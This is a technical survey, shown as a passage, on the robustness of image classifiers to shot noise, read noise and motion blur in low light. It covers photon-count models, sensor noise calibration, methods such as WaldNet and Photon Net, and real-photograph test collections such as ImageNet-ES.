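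In 2021, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and 82% for shot noise, so it made about a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs, reduced these figures to 61% and 64%.

Training directly on noise also helps. *A simple way to make neural networks robust* describes adversarial noise training, in which a small network learns which distribution of random noise fools the classifier most, while the classifier trains to resist it. The small network controls the statistics of the noise but not the individual pixel errors, which are drawn independently, so the method falls between an ordinary noise test and an attack. It reached the best ImageNet-C result for a ResNet-50 at the time.

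This method has a mean corruption error of 63% on the leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The top entry combines DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering training pictures, and has an error of 53.6%.

Some of this progress is specific to the benchmark. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well when Kar and colleagues applied their own corruptions to ImageNet. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are independent pixel noise, which favours a method that trains on such noise. DeepAugment combined with AugMix also gained less on the new corruptions than on those in ImageNet-C.

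The leaderboard covers only ResNet-50s trained on standard ImageNet, and it combines all corruptions into one number, so it can't show how well the larger classifiers of 2026 handle shot noise. A developer can measure this by running a classifier on the saved shot-noise pictures and listing its accuracy for each α. To cover common ISO settings, the developer would also need to generate pictures with α below 0.0064 and some read noise.

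## Very low photon counts and the trade between noise and motion blur

Researchers who test classifiers in near darkness often give the light level in photons per pixel, the average number of photons the sensor detects in each pixel. In the camera model, this number is the picture's average brightness divided by α. A picture with an average brightness of 0.45 has 45 photons per pixel at α = 0.01, and only 1.35 at the highest shot-noise severity of ImageNet-C.

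In *The Secrets of Non-Blind Poisson Deconvolution*, Gnanasambandam, Sanghvi and Chan (2023) trained programs to sharpen blurred pictures at 1 to 80 photons per pixel. They wrote that the count in low light can be as low as 1 to 10, and that even a sensor without read noise has shot noise.

The photon count determines the shot noise but not the motion blur, because the same count can come from a short exposure in bright light or a long one in dim light.

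### What a longer exposure gains and costs

Suppose a pixel detects R photons per second and an object moves across the picture at v pixels per second. An exposure of t seconds then gives

photons = R · t

SNR from shot noise = √(R · t)

smear = v · t = v · SNR² / R

Doubling the SNR therefore quadruples the smear unless more light reaches the sensor. The table uses R = 1,000 and v = 100.

| Exposure | Photons | SNR | Smear in pixels |
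|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ms | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 10 ms | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 40 ms | 40 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 160 ms | 160 | 12.6 | 16 |

Read noise lowers the SNR most in short exposures. With read noise of 2 electrons, the SNR is 2.7 at 10 ms and 6.0 at 40 ms. Adding four 10 ms exposures gives only 5.3, because the camera adds read noise four times. Without read noise, dividing the exposure would not lower the SNR, which is one attraction of sensors that count single photons.

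Splitting a long exposure into shorter ones can help when something moves. Take a thin bright line that shifts by one pixel every 10 ms. In 10 ms, each pixel collects 10 photons from the background, plus 10 more if the line covers it. In a 10 ms exposure, the line's extra photons are 2.2 times the noise. In a 40 ms exposure, the line still adds only 10 photons to each pixel it crosses, but the background adds 40, so the ratio falls to 1.4.

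A program that aligns four 10 ms exposures on the moving line before adding them gets 40 extra photons and a ratio of 4.5. It must know how the line moved, which is hard to estimate from very noisy frames. Goyal (2025) adds in *Robust Perception under Adverse Conditions* that such alignment takes a lot of computing.

Raising the ISO setting doesn't ease the trade, because amplification adds no photons. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, explain the limit with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If C is the correct label, N the detected photon counts and y the picture after amplification and processing, then

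I(C; y) ≤ I(C; N)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No classifier that receives y can be more accurate than the best possible classifier that receives N. More gain can bring a real system closer to this ceiling but can't raise it.

### A classifier that decides when to stop

Most classifiers receive a picture after the exposure has ended. Chen and Perona (2016), in *Seeing into Darkness*, designed one that updates its answer as photons arrive and ends the exposure when its confidence is high enough, so an easy picture takes less light than a hard one.

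Their model for the count in a pixel with brightness x is

count ~ Poisson(λ · t · (x + ε) / (1 + ε))

where λ is the number of photons per second in a white pixel and ε is the dark current (the rate of heat-freed electrons) as a share of that number. They set ε to 3%. When a white pixel averages 10 counts, a black one averages about 0.3. In a separate test, they added read noise and a fixed error in each pixel's sensitivity.

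The stopping rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. At each moment the classifier computes the probability p of its leading label and the log odds

S = ln(p / (1 − p))

The classifier reports the label if S is above a threshold τ and otherwise collects more light. If its probabilities are accurate, its error rate is at most 1/(1 + e^τ), which is 4.7% for τ = 3.

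Suppose one pixel receives 2 photons per millisecond if the label is A and 0.5 if it is B, and both labels are equally likely at first. Each photon adds ln(2/0.5) = 1.39 to the log odds of A, and each millisecond subtracts 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Three photons in the first millisecond bring the log odds to 2.7, just short of the threshold of 3. A fourth photon 0.1 ms later brings them to 3.9, and the classifier reports A. If no photons arrive, the log odds fall to −3 after 2 ms, and the classifier reports B.

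For real pictures, a neural network called WaldNet supplies the probabilities. Its first layer has to cope with very different photon counts, so it starts from an estimate of each pixel's photon rate:

estimated rate = (μ · t₀ + N) / (t₀ + t)

Here N is the count so far, μ is the typical rate for that pixel, and t₀ sets how much weight the typical rate gets. With μ = 1 photon per millisecond, t₀ = 5 ms and 8 photons in the first 5 ms, the estimate is 1.3 per millisecond, while the raw rate is 1.6. As the exposure continues, the measured count outweighs the typical rate. The layer uses the estimated rate to predict the counts at the end of a full exposure, so the rest of the network can process every picture as if its exposure were complete.

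Chen and Perona also let the threshold change during the exposure. They chose it to minimise

η · (average photons per pixel) + error rate

where η is the price of light. If η is 0.001, collecting 10 more photons per pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Chen and Perona tested WaldNet on simulated low-light versions of the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, it needed less than 1 photon per pixel to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy in good light. On CIFAR-10, where the underlying network is about 82% accurate in good light, it needed about 20 photons per pixel to stay within 1 percentage point. Their formula gives the photon count in a white pixel, although they call it an average over the picture. The true average is several times lower for MNIST, whose pictures are mostly black.

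Stopping early often cut the median photon count to a third of what a fixed exposure needed for the same accuracy. But the median doesn't show how many photons the difficult pictures needed. With a constant threshold, many CIFAR-10 decisions came only at the cutoff of 220 photons per pixel. The changing threshold lowered the average photon count but raised the median.

A network trained only at 220 photons per pixel did badly in dimmer light, even when the pictures were rescaled. Its stopping rule depended on the probabilities it predicted, and it often stopped too soon, which suggests that it was overconfident on noisy input.

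The results also depend on a sensor with very little read noise. Read noise of 0.22, apparently in electrons, caused no loss of accuracy on MNIST and a small loss on CIFAR-10, but 0.5 clearly reduced accuracy. Conventional sensors have read noise several times higher. At 1 photon per pixel, a read noise of 2 electrons lowers the SNR from 1 to 0.45. Accuracy also dropped significantly when the camera rotated randomly, typically by 22 degrees over a full exposure of 220 photons per pixel.

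The conversion from these counts to lux again depends on the camera. Chen and Perona estimate about 1,000 photons per second for each lux in a bright pixel, roughly 20 times the earlier figure for a phone pixel one micrometre wide. At 1 lux, their camera would collect 20 photons per pixel in 20 ms, while the phone would need about 0.4 seconds to collect the same number.

### Training with cleaner versions of the same picture

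Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison later tried harder labels on a real photon-counting sensor. *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras* (2021) uses an array of single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs). In a SPAD pixel, one photon triggers a burst of current, so each frame records only whether at least one photon arrived. If the pixel detects m photons per frame on average, then

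probability of a 1 = 1 − e^(−m)

Adding frames together gives a picture with more brightness levels. A pixel that detects light in 63 of 100 frames received an average of about −ln(1 − 0.63) ≈ 1 photon per frame rather than 0.63, because some frames contained several photons that the sensor counted as one. Read noise is close to zero, so σ in the camera model is too.

The training method relies on a "photon scale space", a set of pictures of one scene at increasing photon counts. The pictures in a typical set are sums of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 frames, with averages from 0.11 to 27 photons per pixel. A single-frame picture looks little like a clean one, but neighbouring pictures in the set are fairly similar.

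The network, Photon Net, processes all five pictures with the same weights. Its training loss is

classification loss + w · (average squared difference between the pictures' features)

The features are the 512 numbers that the network computes just before it outputs a label. The second term pushes the network toward computing the same features for a noisy picture as for the cleaner ones. Giving every picture identical features would minimize that term, but the classification loss prevents this. After training, the network needs only the noisy picture.

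The main tests used photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers also displayed pictures of 122 of these species on a monitor and photographed them with a SwissSPAD2 sensor. One comparison method trains a denoiser and a classifier together. The other uses a fixed "teacher" network, trained on clean pictures, to guide a "student" network that receives noisy ones. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

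| Photons per pixel, approximate | Simulated: joint denoising | Simulated: teacher and student | Simulated: Photon Net | Real sensor: joint denoising | Real sensor: teacher and student | Real sensor: Photon Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.2% | 35.4% | 42.4% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 21.8% |
| 0.2 | 31.3% | 39.5% | 48.6% | 16.6% | 20.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 | 39.4% | 44.5% | 55.2% | 18.8% | 24.6% | 32.3% |
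| 1 | 44.2% | 48.1% | 58.7% | 21.1% | 28.3% | 35.8% |

Photon Net had the highest accuracy at every light level. In the simulation, it did almost as well with 0.1 photons per pixel as joint denoising did with 1. On simulated photographs of 196 car models, its accuracy rose from 64.2% at the lowest count to 79.0% at the highest.

This joint denoising network also learned to match the clean original, unlike the final design of Diamond and colleagues. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the Anscombe network would perform at these photon counts.

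Most of Photon Net's advantage comes from the feature term, which compares features. A plain network trained only on simulated bird pictures at 0.11 photons per pixel scored 21.4%. Adding the cleaner pictures raised this to 28.9%, and adding the feature term raised it to 42.4%. At 1.07 photons per pixel, the cleaner pictures added less than 2 points and the feature term added 14.

Photon Net's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the real sensor than in simulation, even though it had fewer species to choose from. The researchers attribute the gap to the sensor's lower resolution and lack of colour. The real test also had fewer training pictures, and some captures contained black patches. The researchers also collected training pictures with the real sensor, so the result does not show whether a network trained only on simulated counts would work on real captures. The scenes were static,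 so motion blur did not affect the results.

### Noise and motion blur together

*Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) applies the same training idea to conventional cameras and moving scenes. It uses two or four pictures of a scene, taken with different exposure times. The shortest exposure is sharp but noisy, and the longest is cleaner but blurred. The same network processes each picture, and training pulls the features of every picture towards those of a clean one. The final answer is the average of the network's outputs.

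They simulated the pictures from video where they could. For REDS, a set of videos at 120 frames per second, they added shot noise and read noise to each frame and then averaged up to seven neighbouring frames. This makes the blur follow the actual motion, but it also adds read noise once per frame instead of once per exposure.

The bird photographs and the MS-COCO photographs of everyday objects are single pictures, so Goyal and colleagues used the shot noise and motion blur from ImageNet-C instead. The noisiest version had shot noise at severity 4 and blur at severity 1, and each later version had less noise and more blur.

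The table shows top-1 accuracy for birds and mean average precision (mAP) for object detection. This mAP averages over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one, so the scores are lower than those from Pascal VOC.

| Method | Birds | REDS | Cityscapes | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean pictures only | 6.1% | 16.4% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Best single exposure | 41.2% | 30.2% | 18.1% | 21.3% |
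| Four short exposures | 45.2% | 30.8% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Two different exposures | 52.1% | 33.8% | 19.4% | 23.1% |
| Four different exposures | 55.3% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

Using four different exposures beat the best single exposure by 14 points on birds and by 3 to 6 points in detection. Denoising or sharpening a single picture first was much less effective. On birds, denoising raised accuracy to 43.3%, but sharpening lowered it to 39.1%.

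Part of the gain may come from extra light. If each version of a bird picture is one noise severity level lower than the last, a white pixel collects 5, 12, 25 and 60 electrons in the four exposures, or 102 in total. With four short exposures at the noisiest level, it collects only 20. A fairer comparison would give every method the same total number of photons.

The method also did worse on small objects in REDS, where mAP fell from 20.3% with the best single exposure to 14.2% with four different ones. The blurred exposures may have made the positions of small objects less precise. However, detection of small objects improved on Cityscapes and MS-COCO. The REDS result is also less certain because another detector, rather than people, labelled its 270 images.

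For a test on real images, Goyal and colleagues mounted four cameras together and photographed moving objects at about 0.25 lux, with exposures such as 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms. They used the maximum gain of 18 decibels, which multiplies the signal by about 8. If the pixels were 5 micrometres wide behind f/1.8 lenses, the earlier photon formula gives about 6 photons at 20 ms and 26 at 80 ms, regardless of gain.

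In the two main examples using real photographs, a detector trained on the simulated MS-COCO pictures found all the objects when it combined the exposures, but made errors on the individual pictures. Goyal and colleagues published no accuracy figures for the real photographs, so these examples show only that the method can work outside the simulation. The researchers recommend choosing exposure times around the camera's automatic setting, because a very noisy or blurred picture can make the combined result worse.

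They also note that their method resembles smoothed classifiers, which average predictions over random noise and can guarantee the same label within a certain distance of an input. Here the guarantee would apply to the network's features, and only if the features of degraded pictures follow a Gaussian distribution around those of the clean picture. They left the proof to future work, so the method has no proven protection against an adversary who changes pixels. Goyal says both Wisconsin methods aim for better "worst-case performance", but he means performance in difficult conditions such as darkness and motion.

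### Recognition with a handful of photons in 2026

A classifier can often name an object with far less light than a good picture of it needs. In *One Photon, Many Worlds*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated SPAD pictures of MNIST digits in which a white pixel receives 0.01 photons per frame. In their examples, the digit becomes recognisable after 20 to 50 frames, or 0.2 to 0.5 photons per white pixel, while a detailed picture takes about 1,000 frames, or 10 photons per white pixel. The lower range is consistent with Chen and Perona's result of less than 1 photon per pixel on MNIST.

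With so few photons, many different scenes could have produced the same measurement. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error returns the average of these scenes, which may be a blur of several digits. Lee and colleagues trained a network to generate separate plausible pictures. They made its training data by taking a picture built from many frames and discarding frames at random. For example, if a pixel recorded a photon in 10 of 1,000 frames, a random selection of 50 frames has about a 60% chance of including none of those 10. The network learns to reverse this loss of frames in small steps.

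If all the generated pictures show a 3, the measurement probably determines the label, even though the details vary. If some show a 3 and others an 8, a confident answer from a classifier is unjustified. In the simulated faces, sunglasses, expression and identity needed different numbers of frames. The simulation assumes a sensor with negligible dark current and a motionless scene.

Ma and colleagues measured how quickly shot noise removes information about the label in FashionMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. They included no other noise. The information dropped rapidly below about 10,000 to 100,000 photons per picture, or 13 to 130 per pixel. At 1,000 photons per picture, people could hardly tell a pullover from a shirt.

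They then classified objects without taking a picture. Their system shines between 3 and 32 learned patterns of light on the object, one after another, and collects the light from each pattern on a single detector. The detector records only whether it detected a photon, and a small network classifies the resulting list of ones and zeros. Each measurement combines light from many parts of the object, so the few available photons are not spread over hundreds of pixels.

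Training such a system is difficult because a detector's random yes-or-no output has no derivative. Ma and colleagues simulated the random detections exactly but calculated how the light patterns should change using e^(−m), the slope of the detection probability at a mean of m photons.

In a laboratory experiment, the system reached 73% accuracy on FashionMNIST with an average of 4.9 detected photons per object, and 82% with 17. On MNIST, it reached 86% with 8.6 photons and 97% with 29. An average of 4.9 photons per object is about 0.006 per pixel of the original picture. An ordinary camera can't reproduce this by changing its ISO setting or software, because the gain in efficiency comes from controlling the light before detection. Ma and colleagues also designed versions that process incoming light without illuminating the object, but tested those only in simulation.

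## Where the model departs from real low-light images

Most of the simulations described so far draw the noise in each pixel independently, with variance αx + σ² and an average of zero before clipping. Measurements on real cameras support the variance formula well. The other assumptions become inaccurate when a camera amplifies a very dark picture a hundredfold or more. The image signal processor (ISP) also changes the noise before a classifier receives the picture.

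### Measured variance

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, photographed a plain board at many exposure times and computed the variance from the difference between two shots taken with identical settings. At ISO 3200 on an iPhone 11 Pro, a straight line fitted the variances almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995). They left out pictures with an average brightness of 0.02 or less, so the result doesn't cover deep shadows.

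Noise measurements can fall on a straight line, as the model predicts, and still give the wrong slope. iPhone raw files contain the maker's values for the two noise parameters, and α levels off at high ISO settings when it should keep growing with the gain. Bhatt and Kaiser's measurements on the plain board levelled off in the same way, but they found much more noise when they photographed textured scenes at the same settings. The phone evidently smooths uniform areas before it saves the raw file, even when an app switches off all optional processing. A tester who calibrates such a phone with a grey chart, as Diamond and colleagues did with older phones, would therefore underestimate its noise. The two Sony cameras in the study did not have this problem.

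Older tests on real photographs also support the formula. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) photographed 50 scenes with three cameras and a Nexus 6P, the phone model behind Diamond and colleagues' noise curves. They took each scene once at the lowest ISO setting and once at a higher ISO with a shorter exposure. They then compared the real noise with noise simulated from calibrated parameters. After correction for small shifts and lighting changes, the real pictures had about 5% more variance than the simulated ones. Errors in neighbouring raw pixels were almost uncorrelated, with an autocorrelation of 0.017 in the real pictures and 0.007 in the simulation.

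Anaya and Barbu reported a larger mismatch in 2014. On a smoothly shaded background, the noise followed the general trend of the formula, but Foi's method for estimating the parameters from a single photograph put the standard deviation about 40% too low in bright areas. The method relies on differences between nearby pixels, which are small when those pixels have similar errors. Shrinking the picture by a factor of two before estimating the noise removed most of the discrepancy. Plötz and Roth note that Anaya and Barbu's data set consists of 8-bit pictures that had already been demosaiced, which probably made neighbouring errors similar. If so, the mismatch came from the estimate rather than the variance formula.

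Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Super-resolving Real-world Image Illumination Enhancement*, also found that simulated Poisson-Gaussian noise looked very different from a Sony camera's noise at ISO 800 and 12,800. But they compared both settings with noise simulated from a single pair of values, so wrong values could explain the mismatch as easily as a wrong formula.

### Noise in complete darkness

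Two kinds of noise can have the same variance and still look quite different. A picture taken with the lens capped and the shortest possible exposure, called a bias frame, records almost nothing but noise from the camera's electronics. The Poisson-Gaussian model predicts that a bias frame contains independent Gaussian errors around the camera's black level, its nominal reading without light. Wei and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* and found several departures from the model.

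Very large errors were more common than a Gaussian allows. Wei and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Tukey lambda distribution, which has an adjustable shape. Before scaling, the value that a share p of the errors fall below is

Q(p) = (p^λ − (1 − p)^λ) / λ

With λ = 0.14 the distribution is close to a Gaussian, and smaller values of λ make the tails heavier. For one camera, the new distribution raised R² from 0.886 to 0.972. The best λ differed between cameras.

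The tails of the noise distribution have little effect on most pixels but produce bright and dark specks. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, Gaussian noise produces an error of more than five standard deviations about once in 12 pictures. A Tukey lambda distribution with λ near 0 and the same standard deviation produces about 35 such errors per picture.

The errors also did not average to zero. Heat frees some electrons even in darkness, and a bias frame's average reading differed from the black level by different amounts for red, green and blue pixels. This colour bias is tiny until the camera amplifies it. If red pixels read two steps too high on a 14-bit scale, the error is about 0.0001 of full brightness. Amplifying it 300 times raises it to about 0.04, which is larger than the common attack limit of 8/255. The error also shifts every red pixel in the same direction.

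Row noise, also called banding, gives all the pixels in a row the same error and appears as faint horizontal stripes. Wei and colleagues modelled it by drawing one error per row from a Gaussian distribution. They ignored vertical stripes, which were negligible in their cameras. *ELVIS* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding objects in dark video, allows for stripes in either direction. The last term in Wei and colleagues' model is the converter's rounding error, or quantisation noise.

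Their model leaves out fixed-pattern noise, small differences between pixels that stay the same from one photograph to the next. Averaging several photographs of a scene reduces shot noise but does not remove this pattern. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Bhatt and Kaiser judged it irrelevant in modern sensors, but their near-perfect variance fit can't confirm this, because subtracting one shot from another cancels any fixed pattern. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) reports that subtracting a measured fixed pattern improved denoising of photographs amplified 300 times, and that a denoiser can mistake a strong pattern for part of the scene. Differences in amplification may explain much of the disagreement. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) describes how to measure the pattern by averaging each pixel over many bias frames.

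### Calibrating the fuller model across ISO settings

Wei and colleagues measured their parameters separately at each ISO setting:

1. Find the gain K, which is α in the units of the raw file, from photographs of evenly lit white paper, in the same way as from a grey chart.
2. Average each colour in the bias frames and subtract the recorded black level. The result is the colour bias. Remove it from the frames.
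3. Average each row. The spread of these averages gives the strength of the row noise. Remove the row averages too.
4. Fit the Tukey lambda distribution to what remains.

They then drew straight lines through the measurements on logarithmic scales, so that any gain has a matching level of read noise:

log σ_TL = a · log K + b + random scatter

Here σ_TL is the scale of the Tukey lambda distribution. A slope of a = 1 would mean read noise grows in proportion to the gain, as it does when all of it arises before the amplifier. The model uses a separate line for row noise. The colour bias and λ had no clear relation to the gain, so the simulation picks them at random from the measured values.

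### How much each term improves denoising

To find out which terms matter, Wei and colleagues trained the same denoising network on different kinds of simulated noise and tested it on real photographs from a Sony camera. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. The column headings show how many times longer the clean reference exposure was than the dark one.

| Noise in the training pictures | 100 times | 250 times | 300 times |
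|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise only | 39.47 | 34.83 | 31.80 |
| Gaussian approximation with variance αx + σ² | 40.44 | 35.67 | 32.26 |
| True Poisson counts and Gaussian read noise | 41.26 | 37.27 | 33.68 |
| Tukey lambda read noise instead of Gaussian | 41.64 | 38.20 | 34.56 |
| Colour bias added | 42.55 | 40.44 | 36.29 |
| Row noise added | 42.62 | 40.55 | 36.33 |
| Quantisation noise added | 42.75 | 40.60 | 36.46 |
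| Real pairs of dark and clean photographs | 42.76 | 40.59 | 36.48 |

Training with the full model worked as well as training on real photographs. In the darkest pictures, the full model beat the approximation in the second row by 4.2 decibels, but a third of that gain came from drawing Poisson counts, which the Poisson-Gaussian model already does. The new terms added the other 2.8 decibels, most of it from modelling colour bias. At a ratio of 100, the new terms added only 1.5 decibels.

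Row noise hardly changed the PSNR, although people notice the stripes easily. PSNR doesn't measure whether errors line up. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and row noise has one of 0.005, the row noise adds only 6% to the variance. But averaging over 200 pixels along a row reduces the standard deviation of the independent noise to 0.0014 and leaves that of the row noise at 0.005. A classifier that combines values along a horizontal edge could therefore react to stripes more strongly than PSNR suggests.

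The benefit also depends on the camera. At a ratio of 100, the full model beat the Gaussian approximation by 3 decibels on a Sony A7S2 but by only 0.3 on a Canon 70D.

### What the ISP does to the noise

In demosaicing, an ISP might fill in a missing green value by averaging its four green neighbours. The new value has half the noise of a measured one, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with each neighbour's. Noise reduction correlates neighbouring errors further, and colour conversion mixes the red, green and blue errors. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, which can leave block edges and ripples.

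The tone curve reverses the brightness pattern of the noise. The curve in the earlier examples, with the power 1/2.2 (a gamma of 2.2), multiplies small errors by roughly its slope:

slope at x = (1/2.2) · x^(1/2.2 − 1)

With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, this gives the following values.

| Raw brightness x | Noise before the curve | Slope | Brightness after the curve | Noise after the curve | The same without read noise |
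|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 2.33 | 0.26 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

Before the curve is applied, the pixel at 0.8 has three times as much noise as the pixel at 0.05, but afterwards it has a third less. Most of that final difference comes from read noise, because the curve turns pure shot noise into noise of almost equal strength everywhere. Raising to the power 1/2.2 is close to taking a square root, the main step in the Anscombe transform. Plain Gaussian noise therefore imitates a finished photograph better than a raw one if read noise is low, though it still lacks the correlations between pixels.

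In the darkest areas, multiplying the error by the curve's slope no longer works. An error of 0.02 in a black pixel becomes 0.17 after the curve is applied, or 43 steps in an 8-bit file.

Plötz and Roth measured the combined effect of white balance, demosaicing, colour conversion and a tone curve on noise. The PSNR of their noisy photographs fell from 39.4 decibels before this processing to 30.0 after it, which corresponds to a rise in typical error from 0.011 to 0.032. Even the higher error is well below the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, 0.08. Denoising also worked better before processing. The program BM3D reached 37.9 decibels when it cleaned the raw image and 34.6 when it cleaned the finished picture, with both results scored as finished pictures.

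### Which omissions matter at which light level

In moderately dim light, shot noise hides most of what the model leaves out. An offset of half an electron changes a pixel with 50 electrons by 1%, while shot noise typically changes it by 14%. Errors in the measured α and σ, or in the simulated processing, are likely to matter more than these omissions. It also helps to allow for noise the source photographs already contain, as *Rawgment* (2022) does when preparing training pictures for recognition. It models noise as a Gaussian with brightness-dependent variance rather than a Tukey lambda distribution because the simpler model still fits real sensors well.

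In extreme darkness, the same half-electron offset is a quarter of the signal in a pixel that holds 2 electrons. Averaging over 100 such pixels cuts the shot noise from 1.4 electrons to 0.14 but leaves the offset unchanged. A simulation at this light level should include colour bias first, then heavy tails and banding. This order is based on the denoising results and on arithmetic, so a classifier might respond differently. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) uses Wei and colleagues' model to create training pictures for a network that outlines objects.

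### Evidence from recognition tasks

There is little evidence that a more detailed noise model better predicts a classifier's accuracy. Most studies instead measure whether such a model produces better training data.

Wei and colleagues counted the objects that a detector recognised in dark photographs with and without denoising. The detector found 1.55 objects per picture without denoising, 3.17 with a denoiser trained on the Gaussian approximation, and 3.43 with one trained on the full model. It found 4.23 in the long-exposure references. Replacing the Gaussian approximation with the full model therefore raised the count, but by much less than denoising itself did. These counts can include false detections.

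The same experiment shows why denoising scores are a poor substitute for recognition scores. Noiseflow, a neural network that learns to generate noise from real photographs, produced a denoiser with a higher PSNR than the Gaussian approximation at every exposure ratio. Yet the detector found fewer objects in the pictures it cleaned, 2.84 on average.

Lin and colleagues tested noise simulations directly on a recognition task. They darkened well-lit videos and added blur, shot noise, read noise, quantisation noise and banding, then trained a network on the results to outline and follow objects. A second network estimated the strength of each effect from real dark videos. They left out the correlated noise that an ISP produces, because that noise differs between cameras.

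On five real dark videos, the trained network had an average precision of 54.5%, compared with 51.1% after training with Cui and colleagues' simulation and 53.5% with the best of the three older simulations. Average precision fell to 39.9% when Lin and colleagues drew the strengths at random instead of estimating them, so realistic values mattered far more than the choice of simulation. The values may not need to be exact, since Wei and colleagues got comparable denoising with parameters borrowed from other cameras. Neither result isolates the effect of banding on recognition, because the competing simulations also differ in blur and other details. Five videos are a small test, although the full method ranked the same on a larger set with computer-generated labels.

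Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of a simulated test in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, using a person detector and raw street photographs from a Sony camera. They matched each person in a well-lit photograph with a person of similar size in a real dark one. They then darkened the well-lit photograph to the dark one's light level, with Poisson-Gaussian noise and a matching ISO setting, and compared the detector's scores on the simulated and real dark pictures.

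The scores for mean average precision and most individual measures agreed within the variation between three runs of 500 pairs each. Darkening the photographs without adjusting the noise gave a consistently worse match. The scores no longer agreed when Pais and colleagues required the detector's box to overlap the true one by 80%. They suggest that people may have drawn the boxes less accurately in real dark photographs, but the detector might also respond to a real difference in the images.

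This supports using the Poisson-Gaussian model to predict a detector's average score, at least for one camera and one detector. It does not show whether adding colour bias, heavy tails or banding to the model would improve the prediction, because the only alternative tested was darkening without a noise adjustment. It also does not test extreme darkness. Fewer than 100 people in the whole test set had an average below 100 electrons per pixel, so at least 1,400 of the 1,500 real dark examples were brighter than that.

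In a separate simulation without extra gain, the detector's mean average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and it detected no people below 3.5. The real photographs showed no such decline because too few were dark enough. The detector's predicted accuracy at the light levels where it fails therefore depends on a noise model that can't be checked with these photographs.

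## Classifiers tested on real photographs at controlled ISO settings

A tester can avoid the noise model by photographing labelled pictures with a real camera, which adds its own noise, blur and processing. The results also depend on how the tester displays, lights and frames the pictures. When a second group rebuilt one of these tests, they did not reproduce its main finding.

### Photographs of a screen and of prints

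In 2024, Baek and colleagues published ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor"), a collection of 202,000 photographs. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with two ceiling lamps on and with them off.

Half of the 2,000 pictures form the test set. Under each lighting condition, the camera took five shots of every test picture on auto exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings. The manual settings combine ISO 250, 2000 and 16000 with shutter times of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16. The other 1,000 pictures were each photographed at 64 manual settings.

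Among the manual settings, the longest shutter time and widest aperture collect about 2,560 times as much light as the shortest time and narrowest aperture, and the ISO setting can multiply the brightness by up to a further 64 times. Many of the photographs are therefore nearly black or nearly white.

The table shows top-1 accuracy for five of the classifiers. OpenCLIP-h was trained on two billion captioned images. DINOv2-g has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images. The last column shows results for the manual setting with the highest accuracy, which the researchers identified after the test.

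| Classifier | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

At the best setting, photographing the screen lowered these classifiers' accuracy by at most about 6 points. Auto exposure did surprisingly badly. ResNet-50 scored 18 points lower with it than with the average manual setting, even though that average includes the frames that came out black or white. Baek and colleagues conclude that auto exposure suits human taste, not classifiers. A bright screen in a dark room might also have skewed the camera's light meter reading.

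Under auto exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the classifier. At a fixed manual setting, it changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* therefore added a second collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, in 2025. The researchers printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them from 28 centimetres away under six lighting arrangements, with the same 27 manual settings. The collection contains 192,000 photographs. Under auto exposure, 12 classifiers averaged 59.8% accuracy on the screen photographs and 34.2% on photographs of the prints, compared with 90.7% on the original pictures.

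### Training on real photographs and predicting failures

Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on real photographs helps. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 pictures outside the test set. In some versions they replaced half of the pictures with camera photographs of them, leaving out any photographs too distorted to recognise. In others they altered the pictures digitally, with methods including DeepAugment and AugMix.

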